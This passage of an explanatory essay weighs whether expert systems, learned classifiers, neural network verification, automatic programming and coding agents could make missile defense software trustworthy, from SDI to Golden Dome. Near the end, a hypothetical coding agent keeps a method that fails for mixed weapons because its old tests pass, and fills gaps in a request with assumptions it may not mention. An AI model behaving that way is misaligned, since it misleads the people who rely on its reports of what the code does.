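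The radar story supports the critics more than it supports DARPA, at least on expert systems. A radar with rules from the best operators in the country would have failed in much the same way if none of them had thought of four aircraft splitting up at the horizon. An expert system can adapt to a new tactic only if its existing rules cover it.

DARPA could make a more modest case. It pointed out that the solution was logically simple, but that the forces at the front had no way to enter it into the computer. With an expert system, a soldier might have been able to add an if-then rule without waiting for programmers at home, which would be an advantage in a long war. But the programmers tested their solution before they sent it, and a soldier at the front might not have been able to do so. In SDI's case there would be almost no time to write a rule, let alone test it.

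Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer who later chaired the same group, went further. According to Roland and Shiman, he and Ornstein maintained that computers were unreliable and unpredictable, and that giving them control of nuclear weapons would invite disaster. This is too strong a claim about computers in general, since people depend every day on programs they have watched for years. It is much more convincing for a program whose first use under real conditions would be in a nuclear war.

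Jonathan Jacky brought the software problem to general readers in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, before the newspapers reported Parnas's resignation. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later collection of his writings, he says he believes this was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. His 1987 history of Strategic Computing criticized the "wide-eyed" predictions for AI and the computer scientists who made excuses for the program. His complaint about the predictions was fair, judging by what happened to the 30,000 rules. The excuses are weaker evidence about whether expert systems could work. Researchers who depended on DARPA's money had a reason to exaggerate, but DARPA also paid for FRESH, which worked.

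### Whether conventional software would have been better

A defender of expert systems could reply that the critics were applying a double standard, because nobody could show that conventional battle management software would work either. If programmers could not test a million combinations of features in a set of rules, they could not test them in an ordinary program that made the same decisions.

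Parnas's other essays largely support this reply. He described conventional programming, too, as "a trial and error craft", in which people write programs without expecting them to be right the first time and then spend at least as long testing and correcting them. He also explained why any large program can fail unexpectedly. In a mechanical or electrical system that engineers can describe by continuous functions, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, but in software it can cause a large one. If a program counts cooling of more than ten degrees a minute as fast, an object that cools by 9.9 degrees and one that cools by 10.1 may get opposite treatment, whether the threshold is in an expert's rule or in ordinary code.

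Parnas had also tried the best alternative himself, which was to use the methods that academics recommended, such as precise written requirements and division into separate modules. In 1977 the Navy asked him to rebuild one of its real-time programs this way. The project was to take two to four years but was still going on when he wrote in 1985. He concluded that the methods reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither. He said he could not build SDI's software even with all the resources he wanted.

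The reply is therefore right that SDI could not have solved its problem by choosing conventional code over expert systems. This removes one reason to prefer conventional code, but it does not make expert systems trustworthy.

Still, Parnas wrote of AI-2 programs, "I trust such programs even less than I trust unstructured conventional programs." One reason to agree is that any rule in a simple expert system can affect any other through the facts they share, whereas a module in a well-organized program hides its details from the rest, so an engineer can study it separately. Some expert systems of the 1980s addressed this problem with a "blackboard", a common database through which separate modules exchanged results, so that programmers could build each module independently. This reduced the problem, but each module still depended on what the others wrote on the blackboard.

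The choice also depends on the task. A conventional program has a clear advantage in calculating a missile's path, because programmers can start from the laws of motion and work out how large the errors should be. To write one that distinguishes a warhead in a balloon from an empty balloon, they would have to make the same guesses about the enemy as the experts who supplied the rules. Good organization would make those guesses easier to find and change, but it would not help anyone determine whether they were right.

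## Learned models as decision-makers in missile defense

One problem that held back expert systems was that people had to state the rules for telling a warhead from a decoy. A learned model avoids this because a training program works out the equivalent of rules from examples. But someone has to supply the examples, and in missile defense the enemy controls the most important ones.

### How a learned model sorts objects

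Training starts with sensor measurements, such as infrared or radar data, of many objects labeled as warheads or decoys. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a paper on recognizing targets despite jamming, uses radar range profiles, which record how strongly the parts of an object reflect along the radar's line of sight. Each is a row of numbers that a radar can usually collect faster than a full image.

The model is a formula that turns measurements of an object into a score, using adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters are arbitrary and the scores are useless. The training program compares the scores with the labels, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeats this many times. Engineers then test the model on examples they kept out of training. They also choose a threshold, the score above which the defense treats an object as a warhead.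 With a lower threshold, the defense misses fewer warheads but wastes more interceptors.

In the following invented example, the model uses only two measurements. One is c, the rate at which an object cools in degrees per minute, and the other is r, the steadiness of its spin on a scale from 0 to 1. Training has produced this formula for the score s:

s = 8 − 2c + 4r

A second formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s into the probability that the object is a warhead. The defense fires when this probability is above 50%, which happens when s is above zero.

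| Object | c | r | s | Probability of a warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical warhead | 1 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 99.99% |
| Typical balloon | 9 | 0.5 | −8.0 | 0.03% |
| Balloon with a heater | 1 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 99.97% |
| Warhead inside a balloon | 9 | 0.9 | −6.4 | 0.17% |

Suppose engineers test the model on 100 warheads and 900 ordinary balloons. It misses two warheads and mistakes eight balloons for warheads, so it is right about 99% of the 1,000 objects.

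The enemy then puts a small heater in every balloon. The balloons now cool as slowly as warheads, and the model classifies all 900 as warheads. Its only correct classifications are the 98 warheads it recognized before, so its accuracy falls to 9.8%. If a defense with 200 interceptors chose its targets at random from the 998 apparent warheads, it would fire at about 20 of the 100 real ones.

The model fails because every balloon in its training data cooled quickly, so the training program gave cooling a large weight and spin a small one. The usual difference in cooling between a warhead and a balloon changes the score by 16 points, compared with only 1.6 for the usual difference in spin. The failure can't be detected from the score, because the model classifies a heated balloon as a warhead with almost as much confidence as it does a real one.

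A model can also have high accuracy and still fail completely. If the enemy instead puts all 100 warheads inside balloons that cool quickly, the model misses every warhead, but its accuracy is still 89.2% because it is right about 892 ordinary balloons.

Engineers could prepare for this by training the model on simulated balloons with heaters and any other tricks they can think of. They could also program the system to flag objects unlike any in its training data. *JointHRRP-Net* requires its model to sort known classes accurately and also reject unknown ones. Such a check might catch the heated balloons, because no object in the training data combined slow cooling with an unsteady spin. The defense would still have to decide whether to fire at the 900 unfamiliar objects.

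Failures are easier to investigate in a rule base than in a learned model, because an engineer can find the rule about cooling and read it. The engineer can also read the three numbers in this example's formula, but real models have thousands or millions of parameters, and usually no single parameter stands for cooling or spin.

### Parnas's objections applied to learned models

A learned model does not use experts' rules, so Parnas's objection that experts give faulty rules does not apply to it. His doubt that there are any experts on warheads and decoys in flight also matters much less, because engineers know what they launched in their own flight tests and can label the objects without any special skill. But they cannot label enemy decoys they have never seen. The enemy has good reason to keep its best decoys secret until a war, and could even fly poor ones in peacetime so that the defender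 trains the model on those.

He also objected that programmers patch a rule base by trial and error until nobody can predict its behavior. Learned models have a similar problem. To correct one, engineers usually add examples and train it again, which can change all its parameters at once, so a correction for heated balloons might alter the model's answers about other objects. Engineers can check for this by repeating their old tests, which is easier than reasoning about a thousand rules, but the tests reveal changes only for the kinds of objects they include.

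Parnas's view that success with one AI problem gives little reason to expect success with another is much less true now. Engineers use similar neural networks, models built from layers of simple units called neurons, to classify images, detect malicious software and predict when aircraft parts will wear out. But the parameters must be fitted to each problem, so one network's success at recognizing traffic signs is no evidence that another could tell warheads from decoys.

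Deadlines are largely not a problem for this one task. A simple network needs about one multiplication per parameter for each object. A network with 13,000 parameters would need about 4 billion multiplications to score 300,000 objects, and a modern graphics processor can do trillions per second. A much larger network would still be fast enough. The slow part would probably be collecting good measurements of each object.

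Parnas warned that a small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its output. Most neural networks are continuous functions, like the mechanical systems he contrasted with software, so a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the network's output scores. But the scores can change steeply, and researchers have often found slight alterations to a picture that make a network misclassify it. An attacker can search for such alterations, so Parnas's objection still applies, although for some networks it is now possible to prove limits on how much a small alteration can change the scores.

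His other objections hold as before:

- The enemy can still change its decoys on the day of battle.
- Nobody can test the whole defense under realistic conditions.
- The attack may destroy sensors that the model depends on. Engineers can train a model to work with missing measurements, but they have to guess which ones will be missing.
- Nobody can repair the model during the battle. Retraining needs labels, and the air separates decoys from warheads only in the last few minutes of flight.
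- The model replaces only a small part of the software. Millions of lines of other code would still have to pass it the right measurements and act on its scores.

A learned model is a better candidate than an expert system for sorting objects because it is faster and does not need an expert to explain the rules. But Parnas's case rested mostly on the enemy's freedom to change the problem and on the lack of realistic tests, and learned models change neither.

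### What can be proved about a neural network

Engineers can still prove some properties of an opaque model. Suppose they want to prove that the model in the example will never fire at an object that cools by at least 7 degrees a minute, however it spins. For such objects, the score is highest when c is 7 and r is 1, which gives 8 − 14 + 4 = −2. Because this is below zero, the defense will not fire at any of them, including those that nobody has tested. The proof is sound, but it does not apply to a balloon with a heater, and it also means that the defense will ignore a warhead inside an ordinary balloon.

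Verifying a neural network takes more work. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. Each unit has two cases, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools are designed to avoid checking them all. A typical tool starts with a range for each input, calculates a range for each unit in the first layer, and continues through the layers to the output. If every value in the output range satisfies the property being checked, the tool has proved the property. If not, the calculated ranges may be wider than the values the units can actually produce, so the tool divides the problem into smaller parts and checks each one. It also searches for a counterexample, an input that makes the network violate the property.

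A standard test case for verifying neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers have built an experimental version from 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network receives five numbers about the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and chooses among five advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verification tool Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

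The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools had become much faster by 2025. The competition checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 checks in total. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47.

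These results are impressive, but collision avoidance is a favorable case. Its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can state in ordinary terms what the system must never do. A network that sorts warheads from decoys would receive infrared images or radar profiles. Engineers would use a learned model for this task largely because nobody can say exactly which profiles belong to decoys.

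Verification tools can handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

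For large image networks, the property is usually robustness, which means that no change to a picture below a certain size will alter the network's answer. Proofs of robustness have a price in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for several networks that researchers had trained specifically to make such proofs possible:

| Allowed change in each color value | Pictures classified correctly | Pictures with a proof that the answer stays correct |
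|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The two rows describe separate networks of the same design, each trained for a different size of change. The network trained for the larger change was much less accurate even on unaltered pictures. A change of 8 out of 255 is only about 3%, whereas the heater in the example reduced the balloon's rate of cooling by 89%. Robustness proofs are useful against sensor noise and very slight disguises, but not against a new kind of decoy, which may look completely different from the old ones.

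The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and a tool called Agate, whose author blamed a last-minute bug, had 955. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they may also have missed some false proofs. They hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. Two battle stations running the same model might therefore disagree about whether an object close to the threshold is a warhead or a decoy.

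Most of these proofs concern a network by itself. In a battle, each decision affects the next, because a shot uses up an interceptor and may fill the sensors' view with debris. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on another competition, in which tools try to prove properties of a whole control system that contains a neural network. Such proofs are closer to what battle management would need, but they require a mathematical description of everything the network interacts with, including the enemy in the case of missile defense.

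### AI in Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the current American program for defense against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Like SDI, it includes plans for interceptors in orbit. In March 2026 the Pentagon raised its cost estimate by $10 billion to $185 billion, according to *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026).

Officials have said publicly that they want automation. At an event in Virginia on 23 April 2026, General Michael Guetlein, the program's director, promised a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the program would use American innovation, including AI, to build an "impenetrable shield". This goal is closer to President Reagan's original one than to the modest deterrent that SDIO planned for its first deployment.

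Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, argued that regional defense had to move beyond isolated systems limited by the speed of human decisions. He wanted an automated network that could detect threats and respond within milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control.

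An AI system could speed up decisions in several ways, which need very different amounts of trust:

- **Sensor processing:** The system combines data from many sensors, follows each object and estimates what it is.
- **Advice to operators:** The system recommends which weapon to use against which target, and a person decides.
- **Engagement decisions:** The system itself decides to fire.

The officials did not make clear which of these they meant. No person can approve a shot in milliseconds, so if Piper's "response" includes firing, the software would have to make engagement decisions alone. If he meant only that one radar should alert the next within milliseconds, he was describing sensor processing, and a mistake would be much less dangerous.

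The categories also overlap in practice. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 objects as decoys and an officer has two minutes to approve the list of targets. The officer formally makes the decision but cannot examine the 900 objects the model left out. An error in sensor processing then has the same effect as an error in an engagement decision. One of Gozzo's interviewees expected much the same of SDI.

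Osborn writes in *Pentagon Says Golden Dome -- "Generational Investment" -- Takes Flight* that AI could compare sensor data with a vast database to tell targets from decoys, and could recommend how to pair sensors with weapons. He cites no test in which a system did so. The database comparison works only if the database contains something like the object detected. Osborn also says that the most important technical details are secret. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents independent experts from checking the claims.

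Officials said in April that the Golden Dome program was ahead of schedule, had an initial blueprint for its architecture and had formed a group of companies to work on command and control. These statements describe goals and management progress, and are not evidence that a model can recognize an unfamiliar decoy. La Nación reports that the Space Force plans to demonstrate an initial capability of its orbiting interceptors, integrated with the rest of Golden Dome, in 2028. Until then, there can be no test results for the complete system.

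A successful demonstration would prove little about decoys if the people who trained the model also chose the targets. In a more convincing trial, an independent team would design decoys in secret and fly them against the defense. The team might not think of everything the enemy would, but the trial would measure how well the model handles unfamiliar decoys. This partly answers Parnas, who regarded realistic testing as impossible. The trial would test whether the model can recognize a few objects at a time, but not whether the defense could handle thousands of missiles with a damaged network.

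Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors are meant to attack missiles in the boost phase, before they release decoys, as well as later in flight. Destroying missiles that early would make the model's task easier, but any that survived would still release warheads and decoys, which the later layers of the defense would have to tell apart.

### Language-model agents

Learned models now include language models that can make plans and use other software to carry them out. Language models probably wouldn't be used to sort thousands of objects in seconds, because a small specialized network can do that faster and with less computing power. They might be more useful for assisting commanders, for example by summarizing a developing crisis or applying complicated rules of engagement. Perry and his co-author suggested both uses for AI in 1984.

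An agent making missile defense decisions would have to stay within the authority its commanders gave it. Engineers could limit it to giving advice and keep it disconnected from weapons. They could also run it through simulated crises, but nobody could watch it handle a real attack before the country had to rely on it.

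## Automatic programming from specifications

William Perry and his co-author argued in 1984 that missile defense needed AI more to produce the software than to make decisions in battle. Most of the AI in Fiala's estimate was support software of this sort. The most ambitious version of the idea was automatic programming, in which a computer would write a program from a statement of what the program must do.

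### From punched tape to compilers

Parnas had heard throughout his career that automatic programming would solve the software problem. The oldest paper he knew on the subject was "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?", which Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army test site in Maryland. Programmers then punched instructions into paper tape as patterns of holes. With Gorn's system, a programmer would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes. Programmers now call such a system an assembler and no longer consider it automatic programming.

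Compilers came next. To add two numbers with an assembler, a programmer might write three instructions: CLA A, ADD B and STO C. In FORTRAN, a 1950s language, the programmer writes C = A + B and the compiler produces the instructions. People called this automatic programming too. Parnas concluded that the phrase "always has been a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

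The history fits Parnas's account, but "always" goes too far. Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, described a running system called DEDALUS that started from a statement of a program's purpose, with no hint of the algorithm, the step-by-step method for reaching the result. DEDALUS rewrote the statement by rules into a program. With a FORTRAN compiler, the programmer has to supply the algorithm. Parnas's thesis would be true by definition if DEDALUS's input counted as a very high-level programming language, since anything that a computer can turn into a program would then count as one. Many of DEDALUS's rules concerned numbers, lists and sets, for which people can write exact specifications fairly easily.

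### The Air Force's software assistant

*Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham and colleagues, 1983) set out a larger plan for the Air Force. It proposed up to fifteen years of research to the Rome Air Development Center, where Gozzo later held some of her interviews. The research was meant for programs of more than a million instructions, such as those for weapons and command. More than a hundred programmers might spend several years writing one such program, and others would maintain it for at least another decade.

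They blamed much of the trouble on the way programmers maintain software. A programmer starts from a fairly simple idea of what the program should do, then makes the code faster by relying on facts from elsewhere in the program. Programmers usually don't record the reasons for these shortcuts. Someone who changes the program years later has to work on the fastest and most tangled version, often without knowing which shortcuts depend on which facts.

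Green and colleagues wanted people to maintain a formal specification instead, written in a language a computer can process. Developers would derive the code through a series of transformations, each replacing part of the specification with something closer to code without changing what the program does. The developer would choose the important transformations and explain why, and the software assistant would carry them out and keep a record. To change the program later, a maintainer would edit the specification and have the assistant "replay" the recorded steps, with adjustments where an old step no longer worked.

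The plan explicitly left out fully automatic programming, because Green and colleagues thought a computer could not turn a good specification into efficient code on its own. The hard part was making decisions such as how to represent the data, which algorithm to use and which results to store. One decision often changes the best choice for another, and little was known about what order to make them in.

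### Assigning weapons to targets

Assigning weapons to targets is a convenient example because it can be specified in one line: choose the assignment with the highest expected number of kills. Suppose a defense has 15 weapons and 15 targets. Each weapon can fire once, at any target, and several may fire at the same one. The weapons are identical, but some targets are harder to hit than others, so a shot at target j destroys it with probability pⱼ. If n weapons fire at that target and the outcomes of their shots are independent, they destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The expected number of kills is the sum of these probabilities over all the targets.

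The simplest program that meets the specification tries every assignment of weapons to targets and keeps the best. Each of the 15 weapons has 15 possible targets, so there are 15¹⁵ assignments, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁷. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 14 years.

With an assistant like the Air Force's, a developer might derive a usable program in three steps:

1. Replace assignments with counts. Because the weapons are alike, it matters how many fire at each target but not which ones. This leaves 77,558,760 cases, which the same computer could check in less than a tenth of a second.
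2. Assign the weapons one at a time. Counting is not enough for a large battle, since 100 weapons and 100 targets would still give more than 10⁵⁸ cases. But each extra weapon fired at a target adds less than the one before: the first adds pⱼ, the next adds pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and so on. The program can therefore give each weapon in turn to the target where it adds most. It ends up with the 15 largest gains available, so no other assignment can do better. For 15 weapons and 15 targets, it has to look at only 225 gains.
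3. Store the gains. The program keeps a list of what one more weapon would add at each target. After each assignment it updates only the chosen target's entry, multiplying it by 1 − pⱼ.

For example, suppose there are three weapons and two targets, A with a p of 0.8 and B with a p of 0.5. The program fires the first weapon at A, which adds 0.8 expected kills. Another shot at A would add only 0.16, so the second weapon goes to B and adds 0.5. The third also goes to B, where it adds 0.25. The total is 1.55 expected kills, and every other way of dividing the three weapons gives less.

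If someone has proved that each kind of transformation preserves the program's meaning, testers no longer need to check the finished code against the specification. Green and colleagues therefore expected that program testing would eventually disappear as a separate activity and that people would test the specification instead.

Now suppose the defense acquires a second type of weapon, so the chance of a kill depends on the weapon as well as the target. The maintainer needs to make only a small change to the specification, but the replay fails at the first step, because counting was valid only while the weapons were alike. Assigning weapons one at a time can also go wrong:

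| | Chance against target A | Chance against target B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapon 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The program takes the largest gain first and fires weapon 1 at A. Weapon 2 can then add at most 0.1, for a total of 1.0. Firing weapon 1 at B and weapon 2 at A would have given 1.6.

The developer therefore needs another algorithm. One goes through the targets in turn and stores the best result for every possible set of weapons used so far. For 15 weapons and 15 targets this takes about 215 million steps, still less than a second, but each extra weapon triples the work, so 30 weapons would take about 36 days. No known algorithm is fast in every case of this more general problem.

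A large defense might have to accept a good assignment found by rules of thumb, as Perry and his co-author had suggested. Its program would then no longer meet the one-line specification, and someone would have to decide how much worse an answer could be and rewrite the specification to allow it. A specification may therefore depend on what algorithms can do in the time available, even if it doesn't mention any.

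### Parnas's dilemma

Parnas argued that automatic programming would not help SDI whichever kind of specification people wrote. If the specification does not describe an algorithm, the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient", which is unacceptable in a system with limited computers and hard deadlines. If it does describe an algorithm, writing the specification amounts to writing a program, so automatic programming changes little.

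The 14-year search is a good example of the inefficiency he meant. But the derivation avoids both results by keeping the specification separate from the knowledge that makes the program fast. The specification is still one line long, and anyone can read it without knowing the algorithm. The recorded steps include the facts that the weapons are alike and that each extra shot adds less, so another engineer can check those facts.

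Somebody still had to know those facts, so Parnas was right that most of the intellectual work remains. But the evidence that the code meets the specification is better, which matters to his argument because it was about trust more than cost.

SQL, the standard language for searching databases, is a more familiar way around the dilemma. A user specifies only the results they want, such as a list of customers in Ohio who spent more than $100, and the database software chooses how to search. It can do this well because databases use a fairly small set of operations, and researchers have studied for decades how to combine them.

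Language models have revived the old argument about what counts as a programming language. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, a recent essay, predicts that unambiguous specification languages will be crucial to automatic programming. It also responds to readers who objected that a good specification language becomes "just another programming language", an objection very close to what Parnas said about compilers.

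### Specifying an unknown attack

Parnas doubted that anyone could write a trustworthy specification for SDI, and this doubt would apply even if computers could turn any specification into fast code. He wrote that automatic programming was "no help at all" without the necessary information.

Even the one-line specification for assigning weapons has several faults. It counts any object destroyed as a kill, so if a decoy is easier to hit than a warhead, a program that meets the specification will fire at the decoy. It gives a warhead aimed at a city no more importance than one aimed at empty desert. It also lets the defense fire every weapon at the first wave of missiles, leaving none for the next.

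An officer who noticed the last two faults could correct them by giving each target a value and holding some weapons in reserve. The decoys are a much harder problem. An engineer could multiply each probability by the chance that the object is a warhead, but other software would have to estimate that chance, and unfamiliar decoys could make its estimate wrong.

Even where the information exists, Parnas had found that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in algorithms. Green and colleagues agreed that the first formal specification of a real system "will usually be wrong". They proposed three ways to find the errors:

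- Users could run the specification itself on test cases, as a slow prototype of the final program.
- A computer could paraphrase the specification in ordinary English for users to review.
- A computer could run the specification on a whole class of cases at once, with symbols in place of numbers, and explain the results.

All of these depend on users who can recognize a wrong answer. If an officer read in plain English that the defense would destroy as many objects as possible, the officer would probably ask about decoys. But no officer could tell whether the program's estimates for an unfamiliar decoy were right.

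Supporters of automatic programming were working on the difficulty of writing specifications well before SDI. One was Robert Balzer of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, who also contributed to the Air Force report. In *Informality in Program Specifications*, Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977) argued that formal specifications would be hard to write even in a suitable language. They wanted to let people give partial descriptions, which a computer-based tool would turn into a formal specification. They tried a working prototype on a few informal examples.

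Balzer (1985) wrote in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, published the same autumn as Parnas's essays, that automatic programming needs a way to acquire the specification as well as an automatic compiler. This is a good answer to the charge that the field was only producing compilers under another name, but a weaker one on SDI, because a tool that helps people express what they know does not help them learn what the enemy will do.

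The Information Sciences Institute made mixed progress. In its *1984 Annual Technical Report* (1985), researchers admitted that specifications were "often difficult to read", because people communicate with each other in richer ways than they do with machines. The *1985 Annual Technical Report* (1986) describes a project that aimed to make software about ten times cheaper to develop and maintain, but people still had to guide the derivation of the code. Another project used an automatic programmer to write expert systems and record the reasons for its design decisions. Once the researchers finished the explanation routines, such an expert system would be able to explain why it followed a rule.

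In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Barstow drew on experience with software for interpreting oil well measurements. He argued that knowledge of the task seems at least as important as knowledge of programming, both for making an automatic programming system usable and for enabling it to handle realistic problems. This is encouraging for oil companies, which have many wells and people who understand the measurements, but not for SDI, which lacks comparable experience.

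### Essential and accidental difficulty

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development in the next decade would make software ten times better in productivity, reliability or simplicity. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in the ideas that make up a program, including its data, its algorithms and the relationships among them. Accidental difficulties come from the way people produce software at a given time, such as with awkward languages or slow computers.

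Brooks argued that if accidental difficulties take up half the work on a project, a tool that removes them all will only double productivity. For a tenfold gain, they would have to take up at least nine-tenths of the work. He thought the largest of them were already gone. Most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, and he expected further improvements in languages to bring less.

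Brooks agreed completely with Parnas's critique of AI. He thought better ways of expressing a program could bring only small gains, because the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". But he was more hopeful than Parnas about expert systems for programmers. They might suggest tests or likely causes of a bug, giving beginners the benefit of the best programmers' experience. He called this "no small contribution", though it would first require experts who could explain why they worked as they did.

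Brooks accepted Parnas's main point about automatic programming but noted some exceptions. Programmers routinely used generators to produce sorting programs, and some systems could write programs to solve differential equations. A few parameters were enough to describe these problems, there were many known methods of solution, and extensive analysis had produced rules for choosing among those methods. Brooks found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend the technique to ordinary software.

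Assigning weapons to targets meets these conditions fairly well. A table of probabilities describes the problem, several algorithms are available, and the choice of algorithm depends partly on whether the weapons are alike. A generator could reasonably have produced that part of SDI's software. Telling warheads from decoys meets none of the conditions, because nobody knew which measurements would be enough to describe the problem.

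Brooks counted algorithms as part of the essential difficulty of software, which he expected to remain. Coding agents now choose algorithms for many kinds of ordinary software, which weakens his case against automatic programming. His point about requirements has held up better. He thought clients could not specify a modern system completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it, so he wanted developers to build a simple version early and let it grow through use. SDIO could not have learned from such use before an attack.

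### Code generators for aircraft

Engineers have since had considerable success generating code for aircraft. SCADE, a commercial tool based on a language that researchers in Grenoble developed in the 1980s, turns engineers' diagrams into code in the programming language C. Airbus used it for flight control software on the A380.

The diagrams consist of blocks joined by lines, and each block has an exact mathematical meaning. One block might smooth a noisy airspeed reading by adding nine-tenths of the previous smoothed value to one-tenth of the new reading. If the previous value is 200 knots and the new reading is 210, the result is 201. The generator turns the block into C code that does this calculation and stores the result for the next cycle. The aircraft's computer runs the code many times a second.

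The engineers supply the algorithm, including the nine-tenths and the one-tenth, so a SCADE diagram is a program in a higher-level language. This is what Parnas said automatic programming would turn out to be. He expected little benefit from it, but in aviation the benefits have been substantial. Control engineers already think in such diagrams, so the people who understand the aircraft can read and correct the specification that produces the code. The language requires every loop to have a fixed limit, which makes it easier to work out how long a cycle can take. SCADE's makers have also qualified the code generator, meaning they have given aviation authorities enough evidence about it for an aircraft manufacturer to omit some checks of the code.

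Aircraft suit this approach because engineers understand the physics of flight and choose the sensors themselves. If a diagram smooths the airspeed readings too heavily, a pilot can discover the problem in a simulator or on a test flight, and the engineers can change a number and regenerate the code. A similar tool could have produced the steering software for an SDI interceptor, which engineers could fly against test targets. They could also have drawn a diagram for telling warheads from decoys, but they would have had to guess its numbers, and the generator would have put any wrong guesses into the code.

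## Code written by language models

Unlike SCADE, which accepts only diagrams whose blocks each have an exact meaning, a coding agent accepts requests in ordinary English. Balzer and his colleagues were already trying to make this possible in 1977. The agent combines a language model with conventional software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next.

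### From a request to working code

A typical agent works in a loop:

1. A person describes the task, and the agent reads the parts of the existing program that seem relevant.
2. The model drafts new code or changes the old code.
3. The agent compiles the code. If the compiler reports errors, the model revises the code and tries again.
4. The agent runs the tests, some of which it may have written itself, and revises the code again if any of them fail.
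5. When the tests pass, or the model judges that it has finished, the agent hands over the result. A person or another model may then review it.

Suppose an officer asks an agent for a program that assigns identical weapons to destroy as many targets as possible. The agent writes one that assigns each weapon in turn to the target where it most increases the expected number of targets destroyed. The agent tests the program on a few small cases with identical weapons, and it produces the right answers.

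The officer then asks the agent to allow for a second type of weapon. The agent replaces the list of probabilities with a table but keeps the same method. All the old tests still pass, because they use identical weapons, but the method can now miss the best assignment.

The Air Force's 1983 plan required every transformation to preserve the program's meaning, so the replay would have failed and exposed the broken assumption. A coding agent's revisions, however, only have to compile and pass the tests.

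A capable agent might notice the problem anyway, or it could write a test that compares the fast program with an exhaustive search on small cases. The test would catch the mistake immediately, since two weapons and two targets allow only four assignments, but nothing in the loop requires the agent to write it.

The officer's request has the same gaps as the one-line formal specification, such as whether a decoy counts as a target. An English sentence also has no fixed meaning to check the code against, so the agent fills the gaps with assumptions that it might not mention.

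### How much code AI writes

AI companies report that language models now write most of their new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Google says that AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

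Both companies sell AI models and measured their own code. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. An outside estimate is much lower, though it covers ordinary developers and an earlier period. A study in *Science*, reported by Fortune (2026) in January, found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions in the United States on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

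These percentages are poor evidence of how much to trust the code. A FORTRAN compiler writes all of a program's machine code, but the program can still be wrong.

Anthropic reports that many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic also estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A website can tolerate the bugs that the review would have missed because engineers can repair it while people use it.

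Neither company's figure is about safety-critical software in particular.

### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job than most of those sessions. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. In May 2026, coding agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

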